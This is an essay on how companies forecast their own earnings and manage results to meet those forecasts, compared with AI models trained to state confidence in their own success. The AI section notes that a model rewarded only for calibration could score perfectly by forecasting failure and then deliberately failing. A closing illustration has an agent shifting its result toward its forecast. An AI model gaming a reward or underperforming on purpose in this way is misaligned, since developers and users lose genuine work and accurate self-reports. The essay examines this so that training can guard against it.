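# Companies that forecast their own earnings, and what they suggest about AI agents that forecast their own performance

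## How companies forecast their own earnings and how a result can be moved

Many publicly traded companies publish forecasts of their own profits. The managers who make these forecasts also run the business and prepare its accounts, so unlike weather forecasters, they have some control over the result they predict. Investors judge them both on how much the company earned and on whether it earned what they forecast. Accounting researchers have studied for decades how managers behave when they partly control both the forecast and the result. The same question now comes up in artificial intelligence, where developers train models both to succeed at a task and to give a probability of success.

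### Guidance and the consensus

*Earnings guidance* is a company's public forecast of its own coming profit. The forecast is usually for earnings per share, meaning profit divided by the number of shares, and it covers a quarter or a year. It can be a single figure or a range, such as $0.95 to $1.05.

American companies must by law report their actual results every quarter, but they can choose whether to publish guidance. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead. An official said nothing in the plan would disrupt quarterly guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports*.

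More companies give annual guidance than quarterly guidance. In a 2016 survey by NIRI, an American association for people who manage companies' relations with investors, 67 percent of members gave annual guidance and 29 percent gave quarterly estimates of earnings per share (IR Impact, *NIRI updates earnings guidance policy to focus on long term*, 2018). NIRI advises companies to publish ranges, because a single figure doesn't show how much a business naturally varies. In early September 2026, 268 of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had guidance for the current year and 111 had guidance for the third quarter, according to Butters (2026) in *Earnings Insight*, a report from the financial data firm FactSet.

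Companies give guidance mostly because investors dislike surprises, according to a University of Iowa survey of 357 financial officers reported by Carrier Management (2022). The researchers also found that many of the officers seriously overestimated how accurate their guidance was.

Outside analysts, many at banks and brokerages, also publish profit forecasts, and the average of these is the *consensus forecast*, which tends to follow company guidance. *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) examined forecasts from 1995 to 2001 and found that analysts reacted quickly when a company published guidance, and were then more likely to end up with a figure the company could meet or beat. An executive in another study said that "analysts want you to fill in the cells of their modeling spreadsheet."

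A company that hits its own forecast will often hit the analysts' consensus too, but the two targets can differ. If a company forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share and the analysts' forecasts average $1.02, a result of $1.00 matches the company's guidance, but newspapers will still report it as a miss. When the guidance is a range, the comparison also depends on which point is used. FactSet uses the midpoint, and classes guidance as positive or negative according to whether the midpoint is above or below the analysts' average on the day before the guidance was issued.

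For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20, including the executive with the spreadsheet. About 81 percent of those surveyed gave analysts at least some guidance. Eighty-five percent said the same quarter of the previous year was an important benchmark when they reported quarterly earnings, and 74 percent said the same of analysts' consensus forecast. Several interviewees pointed out that managers can influence what analysts expect but can hardly alter last year's profit once they have filed it.

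When a company's earnings fall short of expectations, the miss suggests that business is weaker than investors had thought. If the company had forecast the number itself, the miss also suggests that its managers don't have enough control over the company to predict its results. The interviewees thought the market would more easily forgive a miss when the company had given no forecast. Two of the 20 companies had stopped giving forecasts altogether, both after several quarters of losses.

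### Closing a gap of four cents

Suppose a company with 100 million shares has forecast earnings of $1.00 a share for the year, or a profit of $100 million. The analysts' consensus forecast is also $1.00. In November the finance staff project $0.96, which, ignoring tax, leaves the company $4 million short.

One way to raise reported profit is to change an accounting estimate. Profit and cash are different. If a company ships goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts toward December's profit although no cash has come in. *Accruals* are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting entries like this one rather than from cash received or paid in the period. Many accruals rest on estimates. Suppose the accountants have charged $20 million against profit for invoices they expect customers to leave unpaid. If they lower the estimate to $16 million, profit rises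 by $4 million and the company reports $1.00, although its bank balance hasn't changed.

Companies can use more than unpaid invoices to move a result. Executives told Graham and colleagues about drawing on reserves built up in better quarters, booking a deal this quarter that could have waited for the next, and changing the assumptions behind reserves for lawsuits. They insisted that all this stayed within American accounting rules. Those rules leave real room for judgment, and an estimate of $16 million may even be right.

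If the estimate is wrong and customers fail to pay the full $20 million, the company has to book the missing $4 million loss next year, which accountants call a reversal. Suppose the company would again earn $0.96 a share next year without adjustments. The reversal lowers that to $0.92, so reporting $1.00 again would take $8 million of adjustments instead of $4 million. Most of the executives interviewed hoped that growth would cover reversals, but they conceded that small adjustments can add up to a large write-off if the business keeps getting worse.

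Managers can also move reported profit by changing actual business decisions, such as research spending or the timing of sales. This is called *real earnings management*. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, adds that managers must depart from normal practice in order to make at least some outsiders believe that the company reached its target in the ordinary course of business. Cancelling a research project to reach an earnings target therefore counts, but cancelling it because it was failing does not.

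Cutting research is an easy way to raise profit, because companies generally deduct research spending from profit in the year they spend it. If a company cancels $4 million of research in November, that year's profit rises by $4 million. Cash rises too, so the year looks healthy on both measures. The company loses whatever the research would have earned, but that loss may come years later and will never appear in the accounts.

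The cost of pulling sales forward is easier to work out. Suppose customers plan to buy $20 million of goods in January, and the goods cost $12 million to make. The company offers 20 percent off to anyone who orders before the end of December. It takes in $16 million, makes $4 million on the sales and reaches its forecast. But it would have made $8 million by selling the same goods at full price in January. Next year's profit is therefore $8 million lower, and shareholders lose $4 million over the two years. Roychowdhury notes that the harm can last longer, because customers who have had one year-end discount may wait for the next.

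A manufacturer can also raise its reported profit by making more than it can sell. For example, a factory with $40 million of fixed costs that makes and sells 10 million units assigns $4.00 of those costs to each unit. If it makes 11.1 million units and still sells 10 million, it assigns about $3.60 to each. It then counts only $36 million of fixed costs as an expense this year and includes the other $4 million in the value of its unsold stock. Reported profit rises, but the company has less cash because it has paid for the materials and labour in the unsold units. It must also store the surplus and eventually find buyers for it.

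In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 80 percent of executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. On the whole, they denied using accounting moves such as drawing down reserves. This contrast calls for caution because only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and they were describing intentions. The survey also dates from late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives were probably much more comfortable admitting to a smaller advertising budget than to an accounting estimate chosen to meet a target. One interviewee gave a practical reason for preferring to cut or delay spending, saying that auditors can question an accounting policy but cannot easily object to an ordinary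 business decision.

The remaining option, *expectations management*, is to leave the profit alone and shift the forecast, usually downward, so that the result meets or beats it. In late November the company announces that it now expects $0.95. The analysts' consensus drops to $0.95, and in February the company reports $0.96, a cent above it. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) studied this pattern, in which analysts start the period optimistic and then "walk down" their estimates to a level the company can beat.

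A company can also build some slack into its forecast at the start. Most of the finance chiefs Graham and colleagues interviewed guided analysts to a number below their internal target, following the rule of thumb "under-promise and over-deliver." If the example company had guided to $0.95 in January while privately expecting $1.00, it would have had no gap to close in November.

This costs less than cancelling a research project, but it still affects the share price. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller, 2009), a review of the research, found that share prices react strongly to companies' forecasts, so much of the fall that would have come in February comes in November instead. Executives feared that a company that beat its forecasts by a wide margin every quarter would lose credibility, and that analysts would raise their expectations to match.

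A lowered forecast can also be honest. If managers expect $0.96, announcing $0.96 gives investors better information sooner, which is the purpose of guidance, whereas announcing $0.90 gives the managers an easy target. Outsiders can't see what managers expect, so the evidence on expectations management is hard to interpret. Over the ten years to 2026, by Butters' figures, 58 percent of the S&P 500 companies that gave quarterly guidance set it below the consensus, and analysts cut their estimates by an average of 2.5 percent during a quarter. Companies may be talking expectations down, but it could equally be that analysts start out too optimistic and companies correct them. Consistent with the second explanation, Cotter and colleagues found guidance more likely when analysts' first forecasts were optimistic. Companies sometimes guide above the consensus instead. By early October 2026, during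 a boom in AI spending, 72 of the 116 companies that had given third-quarter guidance had done so, a record according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America has never been this upbeat about future profits* (2026).

Managers can cut research or discount goods to make up a shortfall, but only before the year ends. Accountants can still revise estimates after that, while they prepare the results. Roychowdhury points out that waiting is risky, because if the shortfall turns out to be larger than revised estimates can cover, it is too late to change anything in the business.

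A company can also move its profit down. If it is heading for $1.04, it might add $4 million to its estimate of invoices that will go unpaid, report the $1.00 it forecast and save the difference for a weaker year. Many of the executives interviewed said they preferred to "bank" surplus earnings in this way.

### How researchers look for managed profits

An outsider sees the reported $1.00 but not the $0.96 that came before it. To detect such a change, researchers estimate a company's normal accruals and treat the rest as suspicious. They usually use the Jones model, named after the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones.

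Researchers take all companies in one industry in one year and fit a statistical relation between each company's accruals and both its change in sales and the amount of plant and equipment it owns. Growing sales bring more unpaid invoices, which raise accruals. Plant and equipment bring depreciation, a charge that lowers profit without using cash, and this lowers accruals. All figures are divided by the company's total assets so that large and small companies can be compared. The fitted relation gives the expected accruals for each company. *Discretionary accruals*, also called abnormal accruals, are the difference between the accruals a company reports and the expected figure.

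Suppose the example company began the year with $2 billion of assets, including $800 million of plant and equipment, and its sales grew by $200 million. With the average coefficients that Roychowdhury reports for American companies between 1987 and 2001, the model predicts accruals of about minus $101 million. If the company reports minus $97 million, the $4 million difference is its discretionary accruals, which equal the amount it gained from the unpaid invoices.

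Real data are rarely this clear. In Roychowdhury's sample, the model accounted for an average of only 28 percent of the variation in accruals, so its error could easily hide a $4 million shift at a company this size. A company whose customers paid late would also show discretionary accruals, even if it had not managed its earnings. Researchers dispute how far the measure can be trusted.

Changes in the business need other measures, and Roychowdhury's paper supplied the ones that became standard. He estimated normal levels for three quantities, again by industry and year:

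- Production costs, meaning the cost of goods sold plus any increase in stock. Both discounts and overproduction make these unusually high for the level of sales. In the example, the goods that went at 20 percent off cost 75 cents to make per dollar of sales, where the normal figure is 60 cents.
- Discretionary spending, which covers research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs. An unusually low figure suggests cuts. Roychowdhury compared this spending with the *previous* year's sales, because a company that inflates this year's sales would otherwise seem to have cut spending when it had not.
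- Cash flow from operations. Discounts and overproduction lower it, while spending cuts raise it, so a company that does both may look perfectly normal.

He designed these measures to study companies that were trying to avoid reporting a loss, and companies trying to reach their own guidance may not use the same methods. The measures also share a weakness with the Jones model, because a company may spend little on research for lack of good ideas rather than because its earnings were four cents short of its forecast.

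### AI models that forecast their own success

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the simplest score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score rewards correct answers but doesn't train the model to warn users which answers to doubt. Some developers therefore also have the model give a probability that it is right, called its *stated confidence*, and reward it for the accuracy of that probability.

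The timing of a model's forecast matters. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give one probability before they start reasoning about a problem and another after they have answered. The early number resembles earnings guidance, since all the work still lies ahead. It estimates how often the model solves the problem, so the researchers scored it against the success rate over a batch of attempts. If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the ideal early forecast is 0.25. The later number estimates whether one finished answer is correct, so they scored it against that answer alone, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if not.

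The nearest corporate equivalent of an estimate that a model gives after answering is a forecast that a company publishes after its year has ended but before it announces results. Miller's review mentions a 1973 study of such company forecasts. Once the year has ended, managers can no longer cut that year's research spending, but their accountants may still be able to revise some estimates. A model that has already answered can't revise anything in that attempt.

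*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to many answers and 70 percent of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. The financial officers in the Iowa survey who overrated their own accuracy were poorly calibrated. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that gets 70 percent of all questions right and assigns 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help identify which answers are wrong.

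The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, states a 0.7 probability of success for each, and succeeds at seven. Each success scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. If it had overstated its chances at 0.9, each success would score 0.01 and each failure 0.81, for a worse average of 0.25. Understating them at 0.5 would also give an average of 0.25.

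The Brier score is an example of a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring probability forecasts under which reporting one's true belief scores best, provided the forecaster cannot affect the event. A little algebra shows why that proviso is there. If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected Brier score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is zero when the forecast is honest, meaning *q* equals *p*. The second term depends only on *p*, the chance of success, and is zero when either success or failure is certain. A weather forecaster has no control over *p*, but a model that does the task itself can change it.

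The developer wants the model to succeed, but a model can usually guarantee failure much more easily than success. A model that states a 0% chance of success for all ten tasks and then fails every one gets a perfect Brier score. Finlay and colleagues warn that training on calibration alone allows this kind of behaviour, since a model can earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. They kept a separate reward for correct answers partly for that reason.

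## The view that a published forecast becomes a target

Some critics want companies to stop publishing earnings forecasts. They argue that managers who have announced a number will run the company to meet it, even when other decisions would earn more in the long run. In *Just Say No to Wall Street*, Fuller and Jensen (2002) say the trouble starts when a company's plans for the coming year fall short of what Wall Street expects. Chief executives then often tell the managers below them to redo their forecasts and budgets until the totals match Wall Street's expectations.

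Joseph Fuller, a management consultant, and Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, wanted chief executives to give up guidance and instead tell investors about the company's strategic goals, the main sources of its value and the risks. In a summary of their paper *Just Say No to Wall Street*, Jensen (2010) adds that overvalued shares can hurt a company as much as undervalued ones, because they encourage managers to overpay for acquisitions and take other risky bets.

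*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes how one unnamed company set its budget. Each May the finance and strategy chiefs started from analysts' estimates and worked backwards to a profit target. The divisions' own forecasts never added up to that figure, so their heads spent the summer arguing over who would cover the gap. Over five years, net income was the only planned number the company hit. Revenues and expenses were off by at least 10 percent, and managers usually cut research and investment to make up the difference. One division spent five years asking for money to re-engineer an insecure product and never got it. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the project could have prevented. However, the company's profit target was based on analysts' estimates, and Jensen doesn't say whether the company had published a forecast of its own.

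In a 2006 survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 76 percent of 2,686 respondents said companies should move away from quarterly guidance, according to Babcock and Williamson in *Moving Beyond Quarterly Guidance*. That July the Business Roundtable Institute for Corporate Ethics also called on companies to stop issuing it, as Milne-Tyte (2006) reported in *Just say no to earnings predictions*. In June 2018 the investor Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, made the same appeal in the *Wall Street Journal*, writing that companies often hold back on hiring, technology and research to meet quarterly forecasts.

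Most of these critics object to *quarterly* guidance. In their 2017 paper for FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, Babcock and Williamson propose replacing quarterly forecasts with management's outlook for three to five measures tied to long-term goals. Companies would still report actual results every quarter. Managers could manipulate the long-term measures too, but they would gain much less by moving a sale from January to December if the target were three years away.

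Babcock and Williamson also explain what a company gains by not giving guidance. Analysts will publish a consensus forecast either way. If the company's result differs from the consensus, a company that gave guidance has missed its own number, whereas if it gave none, the analysts forecast badly.

### Why managers inflate earnings that investors already discount

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which investors are fully rational, but managers still inflate earnings, and do so more the more they care about today's share price. An economist might object that if investors know companies inflate their earnings, they will discount what they see, and managers will gain nothing by wasting money on it. Stein set out to disprove a similar view that Jensen himself once held. In 1986 Jensen wrote that managers act short-sightedly when they care too little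 about the share price or misunderstand what drives it.

In Stein's model, a company's earnings each year have a lasting part, which drifts slowly, and a temporary part, which disappears by the next year. Neither investors nor managers can see the two parts separately, so when earnings rise, investors treat some of the rise as lasting. Suppose they raise their forecast for every later year by 20 cents for each extra dollar earned this year. (This is the right weight if lasting changes have about a twentieth of the variance of temporary ones.) At a discount rate of 10 percent, 20 cents a year forever is worth $2 today, so an extra dollar of earnings raises the value of the company's shares by $2.

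Managers can secretly borrow from next year's earnings, for instance by neglecting customers. The first dollar they borrow costs $1.10 next year, which is an even trade at a 10 percent discount rate. Each further dollar costs more, because managers give up their least valuable projects first and better ones later. Shareholders would therefore do best if managers borrowed nothing.

The managers own shares and sell a fraction of them each year at the market price. Stein gives several reasons why they might care about that price. A takeover could force them to sell, the company might need to issue new shares, or their pay might depend on the share price.

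Suppose they sell a tenth of their shares. To keep the sums simple, treat them as owning the whole company, since a smaller stake would shrink the gains and losses equally. Borrowing one more dollar brings them $1 of earnings now. It also raises the value of the shares by $2, and they collect a tenth of that, or 20 cents, when they sell. Against this total of $1.20 they set next year's cost, but only on the nine-tenths of the shares they keep. They go on borrowing until the last dollar costs about $1.47 next year, because nine-tenths of $1.47, discounted at 10 percent, is $1.20. In general, they stop when the cost of the last borrowed dollar reaches

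*m* = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *s*) × (1 + *s*α / *r*),

where *r* is the discount rate, *s* is the fraction of shares the managers sell and α is the weight investors put on current earnings. If the managers sell nothing, *m* is $1.10 and they don't borrow. If they sell a tenth, they give up projects that would have returned as much as 47 percent a year, although shareholders gain from any project that returns more than 10 percent.

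Investors can do this calculation too, so they know how much managers will borrow and subtract it. Managers keep borrowing because they can't change what investors assume. Suppose investors expect the company from the earlier example to inflate its earnings by four cents a share, ignoring the repayment of last year's borrowing. If it reports $1.00, they correctly infer $0.96. If its managers borrow nothing and report $0.96, investors infer $0.92 and mark the shares down. If investors trusted the company to borrow nothing, its managers could profit by borrowing anyway. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

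The argument depends on investors not seeing the borrowing. They would notice if a company cancelled a factory, so Stein expects managers to cut things that look like ordinary running costs, such as extra attention to clients or low prices meant to win customers. He concedes that this makes his theory hard to test, because accounts are worst at recording the cuts managers are most likely to make. The pressure also varies between companies. A start-up's current losses are a poor guide to its eventual profits, so investors put little weight on them and its managers have less to gain by borrowing.

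Stein's model gives the critics of guidance only limited support, because it contains no company forecast. Investors in the model react only to reported earnings, so a company that stopped giving guidance would still have a reason to inflate them. The critics also say that managers push results toward a target, but the managers in the model have no target and inflate earnings by the same amount in good years and bad.

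### Pay that jumps at a target

Jensen attributes that pull to how managers' bonuses are structured. In the typical scheme he describes, a manager gets no bonus until results reach about 80 percent of the target. The bonus jumps at that point and then rises with results up to a cap at about 120 percent.

Suppose a division has a profit target of $10 million. Its manager gets no bonus if profit is below $8 million, $100,000 if it reaches $8 million, and another $25,000 for each further million, up to $200,000 at $12 million. If the division is heading for $7.9 million, the manager can add $100,000 to this year's profit by giving up $200,000 of next year's. The company loses $100,000 over the two years, but the manager gains a $100,000 bonus now and loses perhaps $5,000 of next year's bonus.

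At $6 million, the manager has no chance of a bonus and does better by making the year look worse. Recording $1 million of next year's expenses now costs the manager nothing this year and could add $25,000 to next year's bonus. The same is true at $13 million, because the bonus is already capped.

The scheme also gives managers a reason to forecast falsely. Suppose a manager expects to earn $10 million, and senior executives will base the target on what the manager tells them. Meeting a $10 million target would earn the manager a bonus of $150,000. If the manager persuades them that $8 million is realistic, the same $10 million is 125 percent of the target and earns the full $200,000. Senior executives know that managers do this, so they demand more than anyone says is possible, and soon nobody in the company has an honest forecast to plan with. Jensen describes a sales executive at a beverage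 company who understated demand so that he could easily beat his target. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

He proposes that managers' pay rise in a straight line with profit, regardless of the target. At $15,000 per million dollars of profit, the manager who earns $10 million in profit gets $150,000. Pulling $100,000 of profit forward at a cost of $200,000 in next year's profit would now gain the manager $1,500 this year and lose $3,000 next year. The company can still draw up budgets for planning, as long as it doesn't pay or promote people for meeting them.

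In 2001 Chrysler came close to testing this when it tied payments to dealers to monthly sales targets. It paid nothing for sales below about 75 percent of the target, $150 a car from there up to 100 percent, $250 a car from 100 percent and $500 a car above 110 percent. A dealer with a target of 100 cars would earn $27,250 for selling 109 and $55,500 for selling 111. In April Chrysler's sales fell 18 percent, while the industry's fell about 10 percent. Jensen thinks dealers who saw they would miss the April target put off sales until May. One dealer did say that others had cut their orders, but Chrysler's chief executive blamed confusion over how the programme worked, and one month's sales aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

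Straight-line pay has limits, some of which Jensen points out. A manager still earns more by overstating profit, so the company needs good controls and real penalties. If the company resets the line each year based on the last result, managers will again hold back in good years. Jensen praises shares as a form of straight-line pay, but the managers in Stein's model hold only shares and still borrow from future earnings, because they sell some of their shares early. Removing the jump in pay at a target removes the reason to aim for that exact number, but managers may still want to push earnings up.

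It's also unclear how much harm targets do overall. Jensen guesses that abolishing such schemes could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where they exist, but he relies heavily on one sociologist's records from a single machine shop, published in 1952. Targets can also make people work harder. Jensen quotes a review of more than 500 studies of goal-setting, about 90 percent of which found positive results. He replies that such studies rarely measure the harm from gaming, but admits that there was still no good statistical evidence on whether the benefits outweigh it. Kuhn and Yu, in *Kinks as Goals*, found that small retail teams' sales bunched at the level that earned a bonus, as Jensen would expect, but that average sales were higher on days when a bonus was within reach.

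All of this concerns budgets inside companies, and few executives' bonuses depend directly on published guidance. But some people lie about reaching a goal even when they aren't paid for it. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma in which people reported their own performance. Among those who had come close to a goal, 48 percent lied when the researchers paid them for reaching it, and 35 percent lied when no money was at stake. Among people in a similar position whom the researchers had only asked to do their best, 15 percent lied. A public forecast could therefore put pressure on managers to meet it even if their pay doesn't depend on it.

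### What financial executives said they would do

The critics' most quoted evidence is the survey by Graham and colleagues. They emailed 3,174 members of an association of financial executives and got 267 replies. At a conference in New York, another 134 executives, about a fifth of those attending, filled in a paper version. The overall response rate was 10.4 percent, and most of the results come from the 312 respondents known to work for publicly traded companies.

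The 80 percent who said they would cut spending and the 55 percent who would delay a project were answering a general question about falling short of "the desired earnings target". The researchers also asked executives a more specific question about a hypothetical new project that would return 16 percent when the company's money cost 12 percent. The project was clearly worth doing, but it would take 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share, for which the analysts' consensus was $1.90.

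| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Managers were 21 points less likely to go ahead with the project when it would turn a hit into a miss, which suggests that the target itself mattered. By Jensen's reasoning, their willingness should recover once the target is out of reach, because a manager who will miss anyway has nothing more to lose. It didn't recover, and only 12 percent of respondents were more willing to invest with earnings at $1.40 than at $1.80. This surprised the researchers. The result seems to fit Stein's model better, since in that model every cent of current earnings counts whether or not there's a target nearby.

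The survey's best-known finding is that 78 percent of respondents would give up some of the company's value for smoother earnings. Fifty-two percent would make a "small" sacrifice, 24 percent a "moderate" one and 2 percent a "large" one. Steady earnings and accurate forecasts are different goals, although steady earnings are easier to forecast.

In the project question, the prospect of a miss lowered the chance of going ahead from 79 to 56 percent among companies that gave a fair amount of guidance, and from 81 to 64 percent among companies that gave little or none. The companies that gave more guidance were also less likely to say they would sacrifice nothing for smooth earnings (18 percent against 28 percent). They were somewhat more willing to cut spending or delay projects, but those differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The pattern fits the critics' view, but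 it could also come from *selection*, since companies that choose to forecast differ from those that don't. In this survey they tended to be larger and to have more analysts following them, and such companies may feel more pressure with or without guidance.

In one interview, the finance chief of a research-intensive company described "investment triggers" tied to the earnings range it had forecast. If earnings were coming in below the range, the company dropped or postponed worthwhile research, and if they were coming in above it, the company spent the surplus on research or found another way to save it for later. This is the behaviour the critics fear, though the example comes from a single company.

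When Graham and colleagues asked executives why they tried to meet earnings targets, bonuses received less support as a reason than the share price or the executives' own reputations. Forty percent agreed that their companies tried to meet benchmarks to help employees earn bonuses, while 77 percent cited the management team's reputation. Several interviewees said the internal targets for bonuses were higher than analysts' forecasts, so meeting the forecast didn't guarantee a payout. They worried more about their careers, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." They considered a miss especially damaging when the company had issued the forecast itself. Many also complained that guidance kept managers from thinking about long-term growth, but many of their companies kept giving it as a "necessary evil".

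These answers deserve some weight, because executives had little to gain by admitting that they would waste shareholders' money. But they are only stated intentions, and most of the questions covered targets of every kind. Babcock and Williamson nevertheless describe the spending cuts and delays as things executives would do "to meet quarterly guidance". The survey also can't show that the sacrifices were mistakes. If investors overreact to a small miss, giving up a little value to avoid one may lose less than missing would. To learn what companies actually do, researchers have had to look at records of their behaviour. Ron Kasznik tested whether accruals move toward a company's own forecast, and other studies compared research spending between frequent and occasional guiders or examined companies that ended guidance.

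### An illustration: how much of a gap gets closed

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the pull of a forecast depends on what else an agent wants. The agent could be a manager or an AI model. It has forecast $1.00 and, left alone, would produce $0.96. Missing the forecast costs it *w* times the square of the remaining gap, in cents. Moving the result by *a* cents costs it *c* times *a* squared, so small adjustments are cheap and large ones expensive. The total cost is

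*w*(4 − *a*)² + *c**a*².

The agent minimizes its total penalty by closing a share *w*/(*w* + *c*) of the gap. With *w* = 3 and *c* = 1, that share is three-quarters, so the agent moves the result by three cents and reports $0.99. Its total penalty is then 12 points, with 9 for the adjustment and 3 for the remaining miss. The total would be 48 if it did nothing and 16 if it closed the whole gap. If the penalty for missing jumped at $1.00, as in Jensen's bonus schemes, the agent would close either the whole gap or none of it.

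So far the agent cares only about accuracy and would therefore shrink a surplus too, turning $1.04 into $1.01. But most agents also gain directly from a better result. Suppose each extra cent is worth *b* points, with *w* and *c* as before.

| Direct reward per cent (*b*) | Result when heading for $0.96 | Result when heading for $1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.99 | $1.01 |
| 8 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 24 | $1.02 | $1.04 |
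| 32 | $1.03 | $1.05 |

If the result would fall below the forecast, both rewards favor raising it. If it would land above, the rewards conflict, and the agent holds the result down only when the gain in accuracy is worth more than the lost profit. That happens when *b* is less than 2*w* times the surplus, which here is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The cost of making adjustments, *c*, affects how far the agent moves the result but not the direction.

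This may be why so many executives told Graham and colleagues that they would rather save surplus earnings for later than report them. A few suspected that investors punish a miss severely but hardly care how far a company beats its target. If they were right, managers who have reached their forecast give up little direct reward by saving an extra cent for next year.

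## The view that forecasting informs investors and restrains managers

Defenders of guidance point out that managers know more about their company than outsiders do. If managers say nothing, analysts and investors still form expectations, but with less information. In 1984 the accounting researchers Bipin Ajinkya and Michael Gift proposed that managers publish forecasts to bring those expectations into line with their own when the two differ widely. If the company heading for $0.96 a share announces that figure in November and investors believe it, its managers don't have to make up $4 million by adjusting the accounts or cutting research.

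Miller reports that Ajinkya and Gift tested the idea on analysts' forecasts, company forecasts and share prices, and that the data supported it. Managers corrected expectations upward as well as downward, and investors believed both kinds of forecast. Managers who only wanted easy targets would have had no reason to raise expectations.

### What investors gain

A forecast should make investors more equally informed. One way to check is to measure the bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they fear that the people they trade with know more than they do. In a 1997 study that Miller describes, Coller and Yohn found that spreads widened for up to two days after a company published a forecast, but then narrowed and stayed lower until the results came out.

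*Do management EPS forecasts allow returns to reflect future earnings?* (Choi, Myers, Zang and Ziebart, 2008) found that share prices reflected later earnings better when companies published forecasts. Miller notes that the effect was stronger for companies that gave quarterly forecasts, even after accounting for any longer-range forecasts. This counts against the criticism that quarterly guidance distracts investors from the long run. Selection could explain part of the effect, since companies with predictable earnings may be more willing to forecast them, and investors could have anticipated those earnings without a forecast.

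Forecasts of bad news can make investors more uncertain about a company's share price, according to work by Rogers, Skinner and Van Buskirk that Miller cites. They measured uncertainty by using option prices to estimate how far investors expected a share to move, and found that most forecasts made little difference.

Miller also points out that companies published forecasts in the 1960s and early 1970s, long before complaints of rampant short-termism, so forecasting can't by itself make managers short-sighted. But managers then had less to gain from a high share price. Richardson and colleagues cite figures showing that the average value of American chief executives' stock options grew by more than 680 percent between 1980 and 1994, while their salaries and bonuses grew by 97 percent.

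In 1986 Brett Trueman, another accounting researcher, gave a different reason for managers to forecast. Investors value a company more highly if they think its managers notice changes in the business early and adjust their plans in time. They can't observe this ability directly, but they can see how soon managers publish a new forecast, so managers have a reason to announce even bad news promptly. Suppose two companies each lose a large customer and earn $0.96 a share for the year instead of $1.00. One announces the lower figure in June, and the other says nothing until it reports in February. Investors will conclude that the first company's managers saw the loss coming and had time to cut production.

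Trueman's argument also helps explain why the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed dreaded missing their own forecasts. A manager who wants to look far-sighted can either predict the result well or adjust it to fit the prediction.

### A forecast as a check on the accounts

*The Effect of Earnings Forecasts on Earnings Management* (Dutta and Gigler, 2002) showed that a forecast can restrain managers even when they control both the forecast and the accounts. In its model, the manager knows more than the shareholders about the company's future cash flows and can raise reported earnings by "window dressing", which leaves the cash flows unchanged. Shareholders can ask for a forecast and commit in advance to a pay contract.

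Dutta and Gigler found that window dressing is easier to prevent if the manager has to forecast. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the manager learns privately whether the coming year will be good or bad. The company's chance of reporting high earnings is 80 percent in a good year and 20 percent in a bad one. Window dressing turns a quarter of the reports that would have been low into high ones, which raises the chance to 85 percent in a good year and 40 percent in a bad one. It costs the manager the equivalent of $10,000 in trouble and risk. The shareholders want a good year to be worth $100,000 to the manager on average, so that the manager has a reason to work for one.

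Without a forecast, the shareholders can pay the manager a bonus of $125,000 whenever reported earnings are high. In a good year, window dressing would raise the manager's chance of the bonus by five percentage points. That is worth $6,250, less than the $10,000 it costs the manager in effort. In a bad year it raises the chance by 20 points, worth $25,000, so the manager does it. The shareholders then pay $50,000 on average in bad years, of which the manager keeps $40,000 after the $10,000 cost.

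Now suppose the shareholders ask for a forecast first. A manager who forecasts a bad year receives $40,000 whatever the accounts later show. A manager who forecasts a good year receives $125,000 if reported earnings are high and nothing if they are low. In a bad year, the manager could still forecast a good one and dress up the accounts, but would also earn $40,000 on average. If the shareholders pay a dollar more for the honest forecast, it becomes the better choice. The window dressing then stops, and the shareholders save almost $10,000 in every bad year. Managers have no reason to forecast low in a good year either, because they would give up $60,000.

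The example also shows why, in Dutta and Gigler's model, managed earnings are more likely to follow a high forecast than a low one. The manager's pay doesn't depend on the accounts after a low forecast, but it depends on them heavily after a high one, because the shareholders use the accounts to check the forecast.

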